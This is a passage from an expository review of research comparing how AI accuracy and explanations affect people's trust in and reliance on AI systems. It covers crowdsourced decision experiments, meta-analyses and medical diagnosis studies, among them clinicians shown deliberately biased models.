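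Papenmeier and colleagues limit their conclusion to minimal explanations, which show what a system responded to but not how it works, and call for research on richer ones. Their experiment is fair evidence that accuracy affects reported trust more than minimal explanations do in an easy task with low stakes. It does not show that explanations are useless, and it did not test whether they helped anyone find a fault or contest a decision.

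A single accuracy figure may not predict trust very well either. Šabanović and Kapadia (2025) report an experiment in which 364 people judged a classifier used for military security or social media moderation. Its mistakes were either minor or severe, and came at the beginning, at the end or at random points. Trust depended on the timing and severity of the mistakes as well as on accuracy.

### Claimed accuracy and observed accuracy

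People often hear a claim about a system's accuracy before they have any experience with the system. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) separated the effect of the claim from the effect of experience, without using explanations.

The 1,994 participants predicted the results of 40 real speed dates. For each one, they read about a person and that person's date, guessed whether the person would want to meet again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some were told that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others were told nothing about its accuracy. All of them saw the same predictions. After 20 dates, they learned their own score and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

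Before this feedback, people followed the model more often if they had heard a high figure. The table shows how much of the variation in trust across participants the claim accounted for.

| Measure of trust | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switches to the model's answer after disagreeing | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

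The claim still had a small effect after everyone had seen the model score 80%. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, but this made no significant difference.

People generally agreed with the model more often after the feedback, including those who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. This is probably because the model had done better than they had, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants matched or beat it. Yin and colleagues found that trust also tended to rise among people who scored above the model's claimed accuracy but below its observed accuracy. This suggests that people compared the model with themselves more than with its claimed accuracy.

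In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model's claimed accuracy (60% or 90%) no longer affected trust after the feedback when the model scored only 55%. It still did when the model scored 100%.

In the third experiment, 1,042 people heard that the model was 50% or 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 dates. Everyone then saw the same predictions for the next 20. People who had seen a higher score followed these predictions more often and reported more trust, whichever claim they had heard. People who had heard the 90% claim also reported more trust than people who had seen the same score but heard the 50% claim.

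These experiments support the view that accuracy builds trust, and they measure behaviour much better than the tweet study does. They also show that merely claiming accuracy can build trust. In the first experiment, people trusted identical predictions more because of the accuracy figure in the instructions. A seller could gain undeserved trust by exaggerating a system's accuracy, just as one might by supplying a false explanation.

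People can also misjudge a model's accuracy if they have seen it handle only a few cases. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will score 70% or less on about a fifth of sets of 20 cases, and 90% or more on another fifth. Yin and colleagues therefore want designers to tell users how uncertain such scores are. They also suggest asking people to make some predictions themselves before using a model, so that they can compare its accuracy with their own.

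### The average correlation in 90 studies

In a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis estimated the correlation between explainability and trust at 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this moderate in their abstract, but on the scale they use later in the paper, correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are weak.

Squaring the correlation of 0.196 gives about 0.038, which means that explainability and trust share about 4% of their variation. That percentage can make the link sound smaller than it is. If half the users of a system got explanations and half didn't, a correlation of 0.196 would mean that average trust in the two groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. A randomly chosen user with explanations would then trust the system more than a randomly chosen user without them about 61% of the time.

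Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation in the studies' results to real differences between the studies and the rest to chance. Based on their estimate of the size of these differences, the true correlation between explainability and trust should lie between about 0 and 0.4 in 95% of similar studies. The narrow interval around 0.196 describes only the average correlation. A company that adds explanations to its product could therefore see almost no change in trust or a substantial one.

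Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, which can inflate an average of published results. Atf and Lewis checked for this bias with a funnel plot, which charts each study's result against its precision. Missing studies tend to leave a gap on one side of the plot. They judged the plot symmetrical and concluded that there was little bias. They do not report a statistical test, and readers can easily disagree about whether a funnel plot is symmetrical.

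There are also problems with how they chose and described the studies. They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that had both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords, which would miss papers that wrote "interpretability" or "transparency" instead. They say they excluded qualitative studies that lacked the necessary statistics, but they describe 30 of the 90 as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and don't explain how they got correlations from these. The paper also gives the main result as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, with very different test statistics. None of this shows that the average is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat it as accurate to two decimal places.

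A correlation also doesn't show which factor influences the other. In a survey, someone who already likes a product may rate it as both clear and trustworthy. An experiment that gives explanations to some users at random avoids this problem, but the meta-analysis does not report a separate average for experiments.

Atf and Lewis give no comparable estimate for accuracy. The nearest figure comes from the speed-dating experiment, where claimed accuracy accounted for 4.9% of the variation in reported trust before people saw the model's score and 0.8% afterwards. The 4.9% is not meaningfully larger than 4%, and it measures only the effect of a claim about accuracy.

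### Loans and job applicants

Richer explanations might do more for trust than highlighted words. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, compared four versions of a simulated loan system. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was:

- 2.98 with no explanation
- 3.51 with a list of the most important factors
- 3.87 with a more detailed explanation that gave context
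- 4.22 with an interactive explanation that people could question

The order is plausible, but only 15 people took part, so each average comes from about four of them. The rise from 2.98 to 4.22 is about 1.8 standard deviations, more than four times what the average correlation in the meta-analysis implies, and very small studies often exaggerate effects. The paper also gives different figures for how many loan applications participants reviewed, with five in one place and 15 for each system in another.

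Each participant used one system that was about 90% accurate and another that was about 65% accurate. Comparing trust in the two could have shown whether accuracy or explanations mattered more, but Sunny doesn't report average trust for each system. Sunny also measured trust only by questionnaire.

A larger experiment found no such rise in trust. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six applicants for an insurance job, with help from a system that scored each applicant's suitability. About 40% of the participants had some recruiting experience. The system's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts, such as grades and English skills, had affected each score.

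Reported trust averaged 2.97 for accurate scores and 2.53 for inaccurate ones. After each applicant, participants said whether they had expected the score, and their answers accounted for the whole difference in trust. People evidently formed their own view from the CV and lost trust when the score didn't match it. This supports the similar explanation Papenmeier and colleagues gave for their results without having measured expectations.

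The charts were supposed to help people notice inaccurate scores. For instance, a chart might show an applicant's final grade as a serious weakness when the CV showed it was above average. But the charts did not make inaccurate scores more surprising to participants or change their reported trust. They did make participants feel they understood the system better. They also kept participants' own ratings closer to the inaccurate scores, but had no significant effect on ratings when the scores were accurate.

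The same pattern appeared with the 97% tweet detector, where explanations did not raise reported trust but people seemed to follow the detector's mistakes more. The evidence here is better because every participant rated three applicants with inaccurate scores. Still, Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted a different effect and found this one in a later exploratory analysis. It was also small, since seeing the charts accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how far participants departed from the inaccurate scores.

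### How to compare accuracy and explanations fairly

As in the Danish survey, the size of each effect depends on the range of options the researchers include. Based on Papenmeier's averages and standard deviations, accuracy accounts for about 40% of the variation in reported trust among people who saw no explanation. This falls to about 13% without the system that was only 3% accurate, which nobody would sell.

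The measured effect of explanations also depends on the range of options compared. Among users of the 76% system, the choice of display accounts for about 15% of the variation in trust, slightly more than the difference between 76% and 97% accuracy does. Almost all of that effect comes from the random words, which no honest developer would supply. Trust did not differ between users shown faithful words and users shown none. So among realistic options, only higher accuracy raised trust in this task.

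A fair comparison would use levels of accuracy and kinds of explanation that a buyer could choose between. It would test every combination, since the effect of an explanation can depend on how accurate the system is. The explanations would have to be good, and the researchers would need to check that participants understood them. The researchers would also have to decide whether to tell participants the accuracy figure, let them see the results for themselves, or do both.

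The results would be most useful if the effect of an explanation on trust were expressed as an equivalent change in accuracy. In the tweet study, adding faithful highlighted words to the 97%-accurate system lowered reported trust by 0.31 points, and reducing its accuracy to 76% lowered it by 0.37. If trust falls at a constant rate as accuracy falls, the highlighted words lowered trust about as much as a drop in accuracy from 97% to 79% would. A good explanation of a refused loan might instead raise trust as much as several extra points of accuracy would, but nobody has measured this well.

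Researchers could adapt the design in Rechkemmer and Yin's *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022). They gave 1,224 people the speed-dating task and simultaneously varied the model's claimed accuracy (60% or 90%), its observed accuracy (55% or 95%) and its stated confidence in each prediction. They reported the effects in standard deviations so readers could compare them directly.

Among people whose model would later score 55%, higher confidence strengthened their belief that its predictions were right by 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for a higher claimed accuracy. The higher claim also raised the trust they reported by 0.37, but confidence had no detectable effect on it. After people had seen the model's score, observed accuracy had the largest effect on every measure except their belief that individual predictions were right. A confidence score isn't a full explanation,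 because it shows a model's level of confidence but not the reasons for it. Repeating the experiment with real explanations instead of confidence scores would provide almost exactly the missing comparison between explanations and accuracy.

A planned study of accountants may provide one such test. In *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) plan to compare trust in fraud detectors with high or low accuracy, each with and without explanations, but they have not yet reported results. The two accuracy levels will need to be close enough to resemble a choice that an auditor might face.

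For predictions from tables of data, readable and less readable models often differ in accuracy by only a point or two, as in the study by Bell and colleagues. Yin and colleagues mostly found no significant difference in trust between people told that a model was 90% accurate and those told 95%, or between those told 60% and those told 70%. A hospital or bank that gives up one point of accuracy for a readable model may make more mistakes, but users would probably not trust the model noticeably less.

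## Laboratory decision tasks: whether explanations help people rely on AI at the right times

People have to decide in each case whether to follow an AI's advice, however much they trust the system in general. The loan officer in the earlier example made avoidable mistakes both when he always followed the model and when he overruled it too often. An explanation would help him if it led him to accept more of the good advice and less of the bad. Researchers test this by giving people decisions to make with an AI's advice, sometimes accompanied by an explanation, and then scoring their answers.

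### An AI no better than its users

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight in which the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people had to tell fake reviews from real ones. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by copying the AI every time. When the AI is much more accurate than people, an explanation can raise their accuracy by persuading them to accept its answers.

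Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Workers who judged reviews earned five cents per correct answer, plus a bonus for scoring above 90%. They could not earn the bonus by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

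Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and a percentage showing its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the law-school questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the answers, based on a preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either could do alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different. On the law-school questions, the AI was right 65% of the time and people had scored 67% in a pilot. Seeing the AI's answers and confidence raised people's accuracy by about a fifth, and adding explanations again brought no significant improvement.

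On both of these tasks, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer accepted that answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. They therefore did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the averages barely changed.

One exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The AI made most of its mistakes on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and became warier.

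In the law-school task, the researcher wrote a supporting argument for whichever answer the AI chose, including the wrong ones. The arguments did not describe how the AI had worked, so they had no explanation accuracy. This part of the experiment shows how people respond to a good case for a wrong answer, rather than to a true account of a model's reasoning. The highlighted words are better evidence on the latter, although they came from a post-hoc method and were only approximate.

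### A readable formula for apartment prices

An interpretable model avoids that problem, since people can see exactly how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested one in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The simplest version of the model was:

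price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers also compared this version with one that used eight features and gave nearly the same prices, so the groups differed almost entirely in how the model looked.

People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, though following them more closely would have helped. According to Bansal and colleagues' summary of the study, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone.

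The formula has an obvious weakness, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. It gives a price of $1.19 million for a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that sold for $649,000. For an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, it gives $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 is for bathrooms. People who could see the formula could have worked this out, yet they corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who had a black box. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices cut to a tenth.

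Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Readability still did significant harm among participants who did not see the message, but not among those who did.

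The researchers found the weakness by reading the formula, then designed the odd apartments around it. The readable formula helped them find a fault, as readability helped the pneumonia researchers find the asthma rule, but it hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another. A bank could reasonably have its analysts study a readable model closely and show its loan officers only a warning when an application is unusual.

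### Making people think first

Another response is to change when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements in terms of carbohydrate content and flavour.

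Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The researchers expected these three designs to make people think harder, and found no significant differences among the three.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Designs meant to prompt thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
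| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Overreliance fell, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%, which offset most of the gain from reduced overreliance. That trade-off could still be worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one. But when the AI was wrong, even the people who had to think first did much worse than people who had no AI.

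The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so an employer who adopted such a design might see little improvement among the staff who most need it.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people sensibly skip explanations when checking the AI's reasons takes as much effort as doing the task. They gain little from reading them in that case. On this account, explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier.

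The experiments used mazes with four possible exits, and an AI that named the right exit 80% of the time. Suppose a correct answer pays 50 cents, and a person would pay 20 cents to avoid the effort of solving a hard maze. Checking a path drawn on the maze takes 4 cents' worth of effort, and checking written directions ("left, up, right") takes 15 cents' worth. For simplicity, assume that people who check or solve a maze never make mistakes, and that anyone who finds the AI wrong then solves the maze.

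| Strategy | Average value in cents |
|---|---|
| Follow the AI without checking | 0.8 × 50 = 40 |
| Solve the maze alone | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Check the drawn path | 50 − 4 − (0.2 × 20) = 42 |
| Check the written directions | 50 − 15 − (0.2 × 20) = 31 |

With no explanation, or with written directions, the person does best to follow the AI and accept its mistakes, but the drawn path makes checking worthwhile. If the maze is easy and takes only 3 cents of effort, solving it alone is worth 47 cents, so the person doesn't need an explanation. If a correct answer to the hard maze pays $1.50, following the AI is worth $1.20 and solving the maze alone is worth $1.30, so the person stops relying on the AI even without an explanation.

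The results mostly matched the predictions. Drawing the AI's path reduced overreliance in hard mazes and made no difference in easy ones, but Vasconcelos and colleagues did not find the reduction they had expected in medium mazes. Written directions did no better than no explanation. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. When the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw that version.

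Mazes suit this account unusually well because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. In these experiments, every wrong answer came with a path that visibly crossed a wall. A chart showing that low income counted against a loan applicant doesn't prove that the decision was right, however easy the chart is to check.

By the same arithmetic, people have less reason to check a more accurate system. If the AI in the example were right 95% of the time, following it would be worth 47.5 cents and checking the drawn path only 45, so people would stop checking just as the remaining mistakes became rare and hard to notice. People also consider only the consequences for themselves. A loan officer who saves five minutes by not checking a refusal loses nothing if the refusal was wrong, so a bank may need to reward careful checking as well as provide the explanations.

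The kind of task matters outside mazes too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several forms of support and found that none was best for every task. Explanations written by a language model led to the best performance on verbal logical reasoning. This is more encouraging than the law-school result, perhaps because readers can check each step of a sufficiently explicit written argument.

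### Comparison with a confidence figure

A confidence figure takes much less effort to provide than an explanation, since most machine-learning models already produce one, but it may need correcting first. The neural network that judged reviews for Bansal and colleagues gave unreliable figures, so the researchers used separate reviews to bring the figures closer to how often the network was right.

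After that, the AI's confidence figure was very informative. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. A participant who read those 25 carefully and accepted the AI's answer on the rest would have missed only one mistake, so an explanation could add little. Some participants worked roughly this way, and one reported accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%.

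*Engaging with AI* (2025) also favours the simpler display. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness, while written and visual explanations did not. Buçinca and colleagues, however, found no significant benefit from adding a confidence figure to an explanation. They showed the figure only when the AI was uncertain, which may have limited its usefulness.

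People cannot use a confidence figure to spot a mistake that the model makes confidently. A high figure would have made the pneumonia models' error about asthma more persuasive. A refused borrower also cannot learn from "73% confident" what to correct or contest. But if the purpose is to help people decide when to follow the AI, an explanation should have to help more than a confidence figure does before anyone pays for it.

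### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored on different scales. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

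What mattered far more was who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One study used the same design for three tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. Two of them turned out very differently:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
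| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may be least likely to help people who know little about the task.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the poor results come from neglecting how people learn. Most people who use such a system at work will see far more than 50 cases, and they may learn which mistakes to expect. The objection is reasonable, particularly for experiments that gave no feedback during the main task, such as the maze studies.

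Two meta-analyses examined explanations specifically. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) found that people did better with explained AI than without it, but that the explanations were not the main reason. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that explanations added only small gains over AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

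The largest analysis so far is somewhat more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, people improved significantly more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation.

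That finding, which the researchers call exploratory, compares different experiments that also varied in their tasks and participants. It is also based on the gain over people working alone, the measure that misled earlier researchers. If the AI is better than its users at the task, anything that makes them follow it more will increase that gain, whether or not they can tell its good advice from its bad.

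*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, from November 2026, reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. People accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice 61.8% of the time with the advice alone, 63.9% with an explanation, and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of data. The improvement came from following the AI more often, and people did not get better at telling right advice from wrong.

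All of these figures are below the 75% that people would have reached by accepting all the advice. Across the experiment, they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice. They had some ability to spot mistakes, but they rejected about two correct suggestions for each incorrect one.

### More trust without better judgment

People often like explanations that do not improve their decisions. In the beer task, 70% of people who saw highlights chosen by a researcher, with opposing evidence when the AI was unsure, called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. On the law-school questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. The people who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate in either task.

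Buçinca and colleagues found that participants who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to choose the wrong ingredient when the AI suggested it, but not significantly more likely to follow the AI when it was right. Researchers who relied only on a survey after the task would have counted this higher trust as a success.

Explanations can therefore raise trust in a system, as NIST expected, without helping people tell when to trust it. This weakens the case for requiring explanations merely because they increase trust, but not the case for using them to find faults or contest decisions. It also limits what the Center for Data Innovation can conclude from adoption, because customers who trust a product more may buy more of it whether or not they know when to overrule it. To judge whether an explanation helps, a buyer needs to know how often users accept the system's correct advice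 and how often they accept its mistakes.

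## Medical diagnosis: whether doctors should use accurate systems that cannot explain themselves

Most participants in those experiments were online workers judging reviews, apartments or mazes. A doctor who follows bad advice can harm a patient and has to answer for it, so doctors have more reason to ask what the advice is based on.

In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that would advise them on diagnosis and treatment. The physicians rated 15 possible demands from −2 to +2, where a positive score meant the demand was important. The table shows the top four and the bottom three.

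| Rank | The program should | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| 2 | Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| 3 | Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 4 | Make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| 13 | Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| 14 | Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
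| 15 | Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

These ratings don't show that physicians valued explanations above accuracy, because the two demands about error required perfection. Physicians work with colleagues who sometimes make mistakes, and could reasonably accept mistakes from a program too. None of the 15 demands was for a program as accurate as a specialist. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert if it could also explain itself. They added that physicians would reject a dogmatic program, even an impressively accurate one, but the survey did not give physicians that choice.

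The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford University. The other 61 worked at Stanford or were affiliated with it, and had answered a mailed questionnaire with a 41% response rate. Teach and Shortliffe expected acceptance to depend less on cost savings than on whether a program improved care or made it simpler to deliver.

The best-known advisory programs of that time applied rules that people had written, so they could explain their advice by listing the rules they had used. A deep neural network has no such rules to list, so the physicians' first demand became controversial again decades later.

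### The case for accuracy

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) defends interpretability against the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that medicine has never depended on knowing how things work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. London holds that careful testing justifies such treatments and can justify an opaque diagnostic system in the same way.

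London also thinks that a convincing explanation can be a worse guide than a test result. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because a theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. He concludes that a general preference for simpler, less accurate models is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the extra errors.

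Doctors' judgments can be opaque too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes this point in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* with the example of a handwritten number. People recognise the number immediately but can't explain how.

London argues that the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk was right about who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. That would have prevented the mistake, provided someone noticed that predicting deaths and deciding who needs care are different tasks. Researchers on the pneumonia project noticed because they could read the rule linking asthma to low risk.

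The comparison with drugs has two limits. A good drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas much of the evidence for diagnostic AI comes from counting correct answers on stored cases. A computer's correct diagnosis also helps only if the doctor accepts it, while aspirin relieves pain whatever the doctor thinks. London recognises the first problem and wants systems tested in trials that measure patients' outcomes before hospitals adopt them.

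Hinton made the case for accuracy more bluntly on Twitter on 20 February 2020. He asked people to imagine having cancer and having to choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

The AI surgeon would cure 100 more of every 1,000 patients than the human surgeon, which is a strong reason not to ban it. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, an article that quotes the tweet, calls the choice a misleading dichotomy. In one of its charts, the preferred surgeon depends on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

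Suppose an AI surgeon cures 95% of 900 typical patients and 45% of 100 unusual ones. That is 855 + 45 = 900 cures among 1,000 patients, or 90% overall. If a human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, typical patients should choose the AI and unusual patients the human. Separate cure rates for the two groups would show this without any explanation of how the AI works. But a patient may have a combination of conditions too rare to appear in the records, and then somebody has to judge whether the 90% applies to her.

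### Heat maps and the individual patient

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that hospitals could not get both accuracy and explainability in decisions about individual patients by adding post-hoc explanations to an accurate black box. They thought existing methods were unlikely to earn the trust of medical staff, make the system's reasoning transparent or reduce bias. They recommended thorough testing instead, including on data from outside the place where the system was built.

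For medical images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. It does not show what the system found there. If the colour covers the lower left lung, the system may have responded to fluid, to the edge of the heart or to a flaw in the image. Hatherley and colleagues, who share many of these doubts about post-hoc explanations, give the example of a breast scan that a system classifies as high-risk. If a physician disagrees, highlighting a plausible area gives her little reason to change her mind.

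Heat maps can also highlight the wrong area. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a test of seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays showing ten common conditions. The methods did worse than human experts at identifying the signs of disease.

Even when heat maps are reasonably good, they may add little to the AI's answer. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so good evidence on these methods is scarce.

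*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) cautions against requiring every black-box medical system to explain itself. In practice, such a rule would require post-hoc explanations.

Explanations can still help people who check a system before doctors use it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many hospital records. A visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. The prediction was probably correct, since people often call a priest when a patient is dying. But it would add little to what staff already knew, and it could fail in a hospital where priests visited everyone. Researchers needed only a list of the model's strongest predictors to find this weakness.

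### Accuracy in testing and accuracy in use

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate system can sometimes be better for patients, because a system's benefit depends on what doctors do with its advice. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to assess themselves. For the second group, knowing why the AI had picked an area could be more useful than a small gain in accuracy.

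They also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. People do this more often when they are experts in the subject, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque. If enough doctors ignore an accurate black box, its accuracy will do little to improve diagnosis.

Suppose doctors working alone make the right diagnosis in 75 of 100 cases. A black box is right in 90, but doctors accept its advice only 60% of the time. An interpretable model is right in 87, and doctors accept its advice 90% of the time. For simplicity, assume doctors are as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice.

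- With the black box, 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 75 = 84 diagnoses are correct.
- With the interpretable model, 0.9 × 87 + 0.1 × 75 = 85.8 are correct.

The less accurate model leads to more correct diagnoses here, but only on the assumption that doctors follow it much more often. In the apartment-price experiment, though, people followed a readable formula no more closely than a black box. The result also changes if doctors learn to accept the black box more often. At an acceptance rate of 80%, it leads to 87 correct diagnoses. A hospital might achieve that rate by showing doctors good results from its own patients.

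Hatherley and colleagues have firmer support for their claim that good test results don't guarantee good results in use. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, an article from October 2026, describes a commercial model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the model's vendor, had reported AUC scores between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found a score of 0.63.

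An explanation might have raised doubts about this model, but an outside test measured the problem. The example therefore supports Ghassemi and colleagues' recommendation as much as it supports interpretability.

Systems can also deteriorate after hospitals adopt them. The same article describes a study of four systems in clinical use, in which the stated risks became unreliable sooner than the ranking of patients did. If a system gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should fall ill. A system may still rank the sickest patients first when its stated risks are no longer reliable, so a hospital that monitors only the ranking will miss the change.

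Sometimes the most useful thing to know about a system is what it was built to predict. According to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a commercial algorithm applied to about 200 million Americans chose patients for extra help by using medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it selected, but would have made up 46.5% if it had selected equally sick Black and white patients at the same rate. Doctors could question the use of costs without understanding the algorithm's calculations, but only if they knew that costs were what it predicted.

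### Clinicians with a biased adviser

If doctors can tell when a system is wrong about a patient, explanations should help most when the system is badly flawed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

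One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows this model's heat map highlighting bones instead of lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), another model associated being overweight with heart failure, and its heat maps highlighted body fat.

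| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI, in points | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

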